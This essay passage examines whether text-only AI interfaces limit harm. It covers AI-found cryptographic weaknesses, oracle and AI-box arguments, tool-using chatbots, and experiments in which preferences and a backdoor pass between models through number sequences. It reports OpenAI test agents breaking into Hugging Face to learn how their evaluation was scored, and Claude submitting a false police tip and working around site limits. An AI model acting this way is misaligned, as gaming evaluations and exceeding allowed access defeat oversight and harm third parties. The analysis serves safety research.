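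On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing what unreleased models could do. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before any AI found them. According to the companies, they pose no immediate threat to the public. They also do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

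The companies told the US government about the findings and restricted access to them. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The findings are a risk as text because the same description of the weakness that helps a researcher protect a bank can help a thief rob it. The answer can also leak, so it could lead to a good deal of harm even if the person who first asked for it had excellent intentions. Some of the damage could come years later, because replacing the cryptography would not protect encrypted messages that an eavesdropper had already recorded.

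The thief would not have to trust the model. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that some complete attacks are extremely easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Results that only speed up an attack can be much harder to check. The independent check that protected the reader from a false answer in the oracle designs would here also assure a thief that the attack works.

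Even a yes-or-no oracle could help an attacker by confirming that a particular encryption method has an exploitable weakness. The companies' statement does not name the affected methods, though it rules out the post-quantum standards.

### Careful disclosure without slower research

Anthropic published other cryptographic findings in detail in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), which describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk, and other cryptographers could learn from them.

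Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, defends this distinction. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues for careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, especially if people need time to repair them, but opposes slowing the research itself. People gain confidence in an encryption method when it survives serious attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument draws on a long-established practice in the field.

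Her case is strongest where defenders can act on what they learn. Cryptographers already have replacements for the weakened methods, so finding the weaknesses early gives organisations a chance to switch before someone else finds them. Keeping the weaknesses secret mainly gives organisations more time, since another laboratory could rediscover the same mathematics.

The argument applies less well to biology. People cannot update their immune systems as they update software, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than describing a danger. Research into biological threats can still help defenders prepare, but a dangerous answer may remain dangerous for many years after defenders learn of it.

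### Who is to blame, and what the interface prevented

A defender of the old argument can reply that humans are responsible for all this harm, because the oracle answered a question and a person chose to build a weapon or break into a bank.

This is a reasonable way to assign blame. A thief who has copied a clinic's encrypted patient records but cannot read them might ask an oracle how to break the encryption, receive a correct method and use it to blackmail the patients. The thief would be responsible, perhaps together with the company that allowed the oracle to answer, while the oracle may have had no aims.

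But the patients suffer just as much whoever is to blame. The records might have stayed secret if the oracle had refused to answer, whereas an oracle that could run the attack itself would have saved the thief a little work without changing the result. The harm depended on the thief getting the answer, and the text-only interface did nothing to prevent that.

It can also be impossible to tell from an answer whose purpose it serves. An AI that wanted the records exposed for its own reasons could give the thief the same method, word for word. It would not need to deceive or persuade the thief, who would already want the same thing. As with Vinge's prisoner, the old argument is still wrong when restricted to harms that an AI intends.

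The malicious reader may even be the person in charge of the box. The 2012 paper on oracles warned that an oracle's owners could use it to seize power. Such a gatekeeper has no reason to release the AI and may be very good at resisting its arguments.

### What does protect people

Refusals protect people by keeping a dangerous answer from a reader who would misuse it. They work the same way whether or not the model has tools, and they depend on the model or a filter recognising the danger. They offer little protection if people can download a model and retrain it to answer.

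Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but false answer may deter a determined user better than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. This would be a hazardous policy for an oracle, because filters sometimes mistake harmless questions for dangerous ones, and a doctor or student might trust and follow a deliberately false answer.

Access limits control who can ask. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and that it would initially reserve the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers. Restricting who can read the cryptographic findings works on the same principle.

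In biology, the difficulty of lab work gives further protection. The text-only interface contributes a little to this, because a chatbot that can only write text cannot do the lab work itself. But it can make the work easier by correcting the reader's mistakes, and it gets better at this as models improve. In an attack on encryption, once the chatbot has written the program, the reader may only have to copy and run it.

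## From text to action: what changed when chatbots were given tools

When a text-only chatbot writes a program for a thief, the thief still has to copy it out of the chat window and run it. This takes very little work, but the program does nothing until someone does it. Tool access removes the need for that person by letting a model's output trigger actions directly, such as running code, opening web pages or placing orders.

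### Plug-ins and loops

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and stayed text-only for less than four months. On 23 March 2023, OpenAI announced plug-ins that connected the chatbot to other companies' services (Willison, 2023, *ChatGPT plugins*). Willison thought the feature could destroy or launch "a thousand startups". Expedia, Instacart, Slack and others built the first plug-ins, and OpenAI added its own web browser and code interpreter.

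In its announcement, OpenAI said that a language model by itself can only "emit text", and that another process has to carry out any instructions in the text. OpenAI said it was adding plug-ins partly because users had been asking for them since ChatGPT's launch and many developers were already trying similar ideas. It also cited its own research, which found that models with tools would probably have much greater economic effects than those without.

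A week later, on 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small company in Edinburgh (Fortune, 2023), uploaded a program called Auto-GPT. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user stated a goal, GPT-4 wrote a next step, and the program carried it out and returned the result to GPT-4, which then wrote another step. According to Inc42, the purpose was to automate projects that would otherwise have needed repeated human effort. Other developers soon made their own versions.

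The programmer Simon Willison connected ChatGPT to his own software the day after OpenAI's announcement. In *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*, he explains that his open-source project Datasette publishes databases online. He knew from earlier experiments that GPT models could write database queries, so they seemed to him a perfect match for Datasette.

OpenAI, Richards and Willison connected models to tools on their own initiative because they wanted something useful, and none of them describes a model asking for tools. In the AI-box games, by contrast, the AI player had to persuade the gatekeeper to release it.

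Willison only needed to know that a model could write a working query, and he found that out by testing it. This counts against the objection that ChatGPT's good answers had persuaded him and the others, which a defender of the old argument might raise here as with the museum manager.

### An old prediction about profit

Some writers on AI risk had expected this. The researcher Kaj Sotala objected to treating escape from a box as a necessary step towards catastrophe. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he argued that there were many possible routes to disaster, any one of which could be enough. His book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) lists intentional release alongside escape as a way for an AI to become able to act on its own.

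The reason to release an AI system was largely economic. Sotala wrote that the incentive to hand control to AI systems would grow as they made up more of the economy. Competition would strengthen that incentive. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) expected autonomous systems to take over wherever the stakes are high, opponents adapt and decisions must be fast. In air combat, for example, a pilot who waits for a human to approve each move may lose to a machine that doesn't.

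The events of 2023 fit the prediction fairly well, although profit was not the only motive. OpenAI had obvious commercial reasons to offer plug-ins, which went to paying subscribers first, but Richards and Willison gave their software away simply because it was useful.

It is also a weaker test than it looks, because Sotala was worried about systems that could cause a catastrophe, and nobody connecting GPT-4 to a restaurant-booking service believed it was one. A company might still refuse to connect a model it thought truly dangerous. But people build the connections while the models are weak, and customers come to depend on them, so a company that left a stronger model unconnected would be taking away something customers already had.

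Researchers who work on oracles could reply that they never meant their designs for a market. A single careful project with no customers to please might use an oracle for a few months to answer a few vital questions. This would rebut the argument about profit only if no competitor had a similar system.

### What the first tools allowed

When OpenAI announced the plug-ins, it warned that they could take "harmful or unintended actions" and help people defraud others. Testers had found that plug-ins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, among other things. The company released the tools gradually and limited what each one could do.

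| Tool in March 2023 | What the model's output could trigger | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Searching for and fetching pages | Submit forms |
| Code interpreter | Running Python programs | Reach the internet |
| Document search | Finding passages in a user's files | Change anything outside the chat |
| Instacart | Putting together a grocery order | Complete the purchase |

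ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* reports a company demonstration in which ChatGPT found a recipe, placed an order for the ingredients and then directed the user to Instacart's site, where a person still had to check out and pay.

Tool access is a matter of degree. A model that can fetch pages but not submit forms can learn a great deal from the web but change very little on it. If a model prepares a grocery order and a person reviews it at checkout, that person can stop it, but they have little reason to suspect a list of groceries they asked for.

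### One line, displayed and executed

The difference between an answer and an action can lie entirely outside the text. Suppose that someone asks a chatbot how to make a folder for recipes on their computer, and it replies with this line:

`mkdir recipes`

The first word is a standard command for creating a folder, and the second is the folder's name. In a text-only interface, the line appears on the screen and nothing else happens. The user may then type it into the computer's command window, make the folder some other way or forget about it.

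With a tool attached, the process goes differently:

1. A developer gives the model a written description of the tool, including the format for requesting a command.
2. The user asks for somewhere to keep recipes.
3. The model writes `mkdir recipes` in that format.
4. A program recognises the format and passes the line to the operating system.
5. The operating system creates the folder.
6. The program adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

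The model has produced the same characters in both cases. In the second case, it may not even matter whether the user sees them.

The program at step 4 checks whether the line has the right format and perhaps whether the command is on a list of permitted ones. Neither reasons nor emotional appeals affect this check, so the old argument, which assumed a reader who has to be persuaded, does not apply.

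Developers can put a person back between steps 3 and 4 by asking the user to approve each command. This restores some of the protection of a text-only interface, but how much depends on how carefully the user checks the commands. After approving a hundred harmless commands, many users would probably approve the next one without checking it.

Step 6 matters as much as step 4. Someone who copies commands by hand also has to copy the results back, or the model cannot react to them. The loop lets the model try something, see the error message and try again many times in an hour.

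### Numbers that carry a preference

Text can also change a machine that does not treat it as a command. Developers often fine-tune a language model by training it further on a set of examples, which another model may have written. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained this way could acquire a preference from the model that wrote its examples, even if the examples were only numbers. They called this subliminal learning.

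Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models, including one called Qwen2.5-7B. With wolves as the preference, it works like this:

1. The researchers instruct one copy of the model, the teacher, to love wolves. They then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except such numbers and the separators between them, and keep 10,000 replies.
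3. They fine-tune another copy, the student, on those replies. The student never receives the instruction about wolves.
4. They ask the student what its favourite animal is, using 50 different prompts and collecting 100 replies to each.

Before the training, 8.9% of the model's replies mentioned wolves. Afterwards, the share depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's question. Here, the prompt identified the model as Qwen or as ChatGPT, or was empty.

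| System prompt in training | System prompt when asked | Replies mentioning wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | Empty | 12.9% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |

The effect is large when the two prompts match and mostly disappears when they differ. It also depends on the training method, and these figures come from LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. In a model's table of numbers with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning can change all 16 million entries. LoRA instead trains two thin tables and adds their product to the large one. At a "rank" of 8, the thin tables have 4,000 × 8 entries each, or 64,000 in total.

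With the Qwen prompt throughout, the share of replies mentioning wolves was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, subliminal learning disappeared. There was no effect at any rank for some animals, such as dolphins, or for another model, Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behaviour.

### How the numbers can do it

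The teacher and student must come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises research that helps to explain why. An instruction to love wolves shifts the model's internal state in a particular direction, which slightly changes how likely it is to choose each digit. Usually it still chooses the same one. But if it would have chosen 4 with a probability of 51% and 7 with 49%, a small shift can make 7 more likely than 4. If researchers exclude these rare cases from the student's training, most of the effect goes away.

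The student learns to reproduce the teacher's digits. It can do this by shifting its internal state in the same direction as the teacher's, which also makes it more likely to name wolves. In a model with a different base, the shift that reproduces the digits would have no particular connection with wolves.

Related preferences can also transfer from teacher to student models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes teachers with a favourite colour, such as emerald, whose students often became more likely to name that colour or a similar one.

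*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that traits more serious than a fondness for wolves can also pass from one model to another through number sequences. One was a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. In this case, the model switched to French after a female name. Another was a tendency to hack in a chess game. In the chess experiment, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely choices at each point, which contain much more information than the numbers alone. The backdoor also passed through the written numbers alone, but this took 4.5 million sequences, compared with 90,000 when the student had the probabilities.

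A human gatekeeper would not prevent this. Someone could read all 10,000 number sequences and pass them on without being persuaded of anything, because the sequences contain no argument, false claim or visible instruction. A text-only interface would not help either, since the teacher's output is already only text. Any harm would come from someone's decision to use that text for training.

The conditions limit the danger. A developer can train a model with a different base, or look for the trait in the student afterwards. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* presents a way to identify acquired traits from the LoRA adapter, without the training data. The main concern is a company that trains its next model on text from an earlier version with the same base. Experiments in which researchers told the teacher model to love an animal do not test whether a misaligned system could use this channel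 deliberately.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a task. These agents were supposed to be solving computer security exercises, isolated from the internet and from one another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored their work, so that they could pass exercises they could not solve, some of which had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*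 (2026), the effort did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and the software it distributes was not compromised. The incident also affected OpenAI's research systems, but not its customers' data.

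The agents did not have to persuade any human. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and writes that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". People had started the tests, supplied the tools and reduced the usual safeguards, but nobody was deciding whether to approve the agents' actions.

OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on, which could lead them into behaviour nobody intended. If an agent can be a reader, some of this influence between machines may count as persuasion.

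OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, so they were in a box in the ordinary sense. But in the old argument, the box's only outlet leads to a human gatekeeper. An environment for testing agents needs to run code and install software, so its outlets lead to other programs. Its security depends on whether those programs have flaws rather than on whether a gatekeeper can say no.

Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. With a text-only interface, a person would have had to copy each command and return the result. At half a minute per event, this would have taken about 142 hours, or three and a half working weeks, though the figure is only illustrative because one command can cause several events. A determined accomplice could have done the work with help, but an employee who had agreed only to run security exercises would have had many chances to question why the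 commands involved someone else's servers.

### Forms on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that included submitting sensitive forms, accessing restricted data and running commands on a server. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

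The best-documented case happened on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude filled in a form saying that it might have information about one of the murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never went to the police. The police learned of it in October, when Anthropic told them.

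Submitting the tip required no persuasion, because a web server accepts a form from anyone who completes it properly. The tip could have harmed the murder investigation only if a detective had believed it, and no detective saw it. Text-only chatbots already posed this kind of risk, but they show their answers to the person who asked. A chatbot that can submit forms through a browser can also send text to strangers who do not know that an AI wrote it.

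OpenAI's browser of March 2023 could not have sent the tip, because it could not submit forms. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to its own incidents with a broader restriction, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company is also changing Claude's training, because in most of the cases Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

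In the earlier incidents, a model gained access without anyone deciding to release it, for profit or for any other reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Claude then attacked real systems, including a company's website.

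### More tools, but also better models

The ChatGPT of 2022 could only write, while the agents of July 2026 can also use tools. But the models also became far more capable in those years, so tools may not account for all of the difference in harm.

| | Text shown to a person | Tools attached |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 2022 and 2023 | ChatGPT at its launch | Auto-GPT |
| Models of 2026 | Chatbots in the persuasion experiments | The agents that attacked Hugging Face |

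The right-hand column shows that tools alone are not enough. Auto-GPT could act on its own output in 2023, and nothing like the break-in at Hugging Face followed. The models behind it were not capable of such an attack. The systems in the bottom row are more similar in ability, but researchers had asked the chatbots to discuss public policy and the agents to break into software.

A fairer test would give one model the same tasks with and without tools. Nobody seems to have published such a test for harmful behaviour. Part of the result would be predictable, because a model without tools cannot take any actions itself. Researchers would learn more from what people did with its text. They could show the model's proposed commands to the staff who normally supervise it and record how many harmful ones the staff ran.

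The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, as quoted by CyberScoop. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary system prompt and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and users. This supports the view that a model's surroundings strongly affect its behaviour even when its abilities stay the same. Anthropic similarly considers the behaviour in its earlier security incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

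However, ChatGPT's ordinary set-up also includes tools. The comparison therefore separates the effect of the model from that of its instructions and surroundings, but does not isolate tool access. The importance of a "more than a hundredfold" reduction also depends on the starting rate and the number of uses. If a model attempted something harmful in one of every 100 runs under test conditions, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 10,000, or 100 attempts in a million runs.

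Capability and access are also hard to separate because capability leads to access. Willison connected a model to his databases because it had become good enough to write queries. If people keep finding better reasons to connect models as the models improve, as Sotala expected, a very capable text-only model will be unusual, and whoever keeps it text-only will probably have special reasons for caution. Comparing such models with connected ones would therefore partly measure how cautious their owners are.

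Counting incidents by type of system would not settle the matter either. A fair comparison would also require the number of conversations or tasks each type handled, and companies rarely publish those figures. The count would miss a larger share of the harm from chatbots than from agents, because agents leave logs. Hugging Face could reconstruct an attack from thousands of recorded events, and Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for signs of trouble. When someone follows a bad answer from a chatbot, the transcript contains only a question and a reasonable-looking reply. The museum manager's lost descriptions would not appear in it, and the manager might not discover the loss for years.
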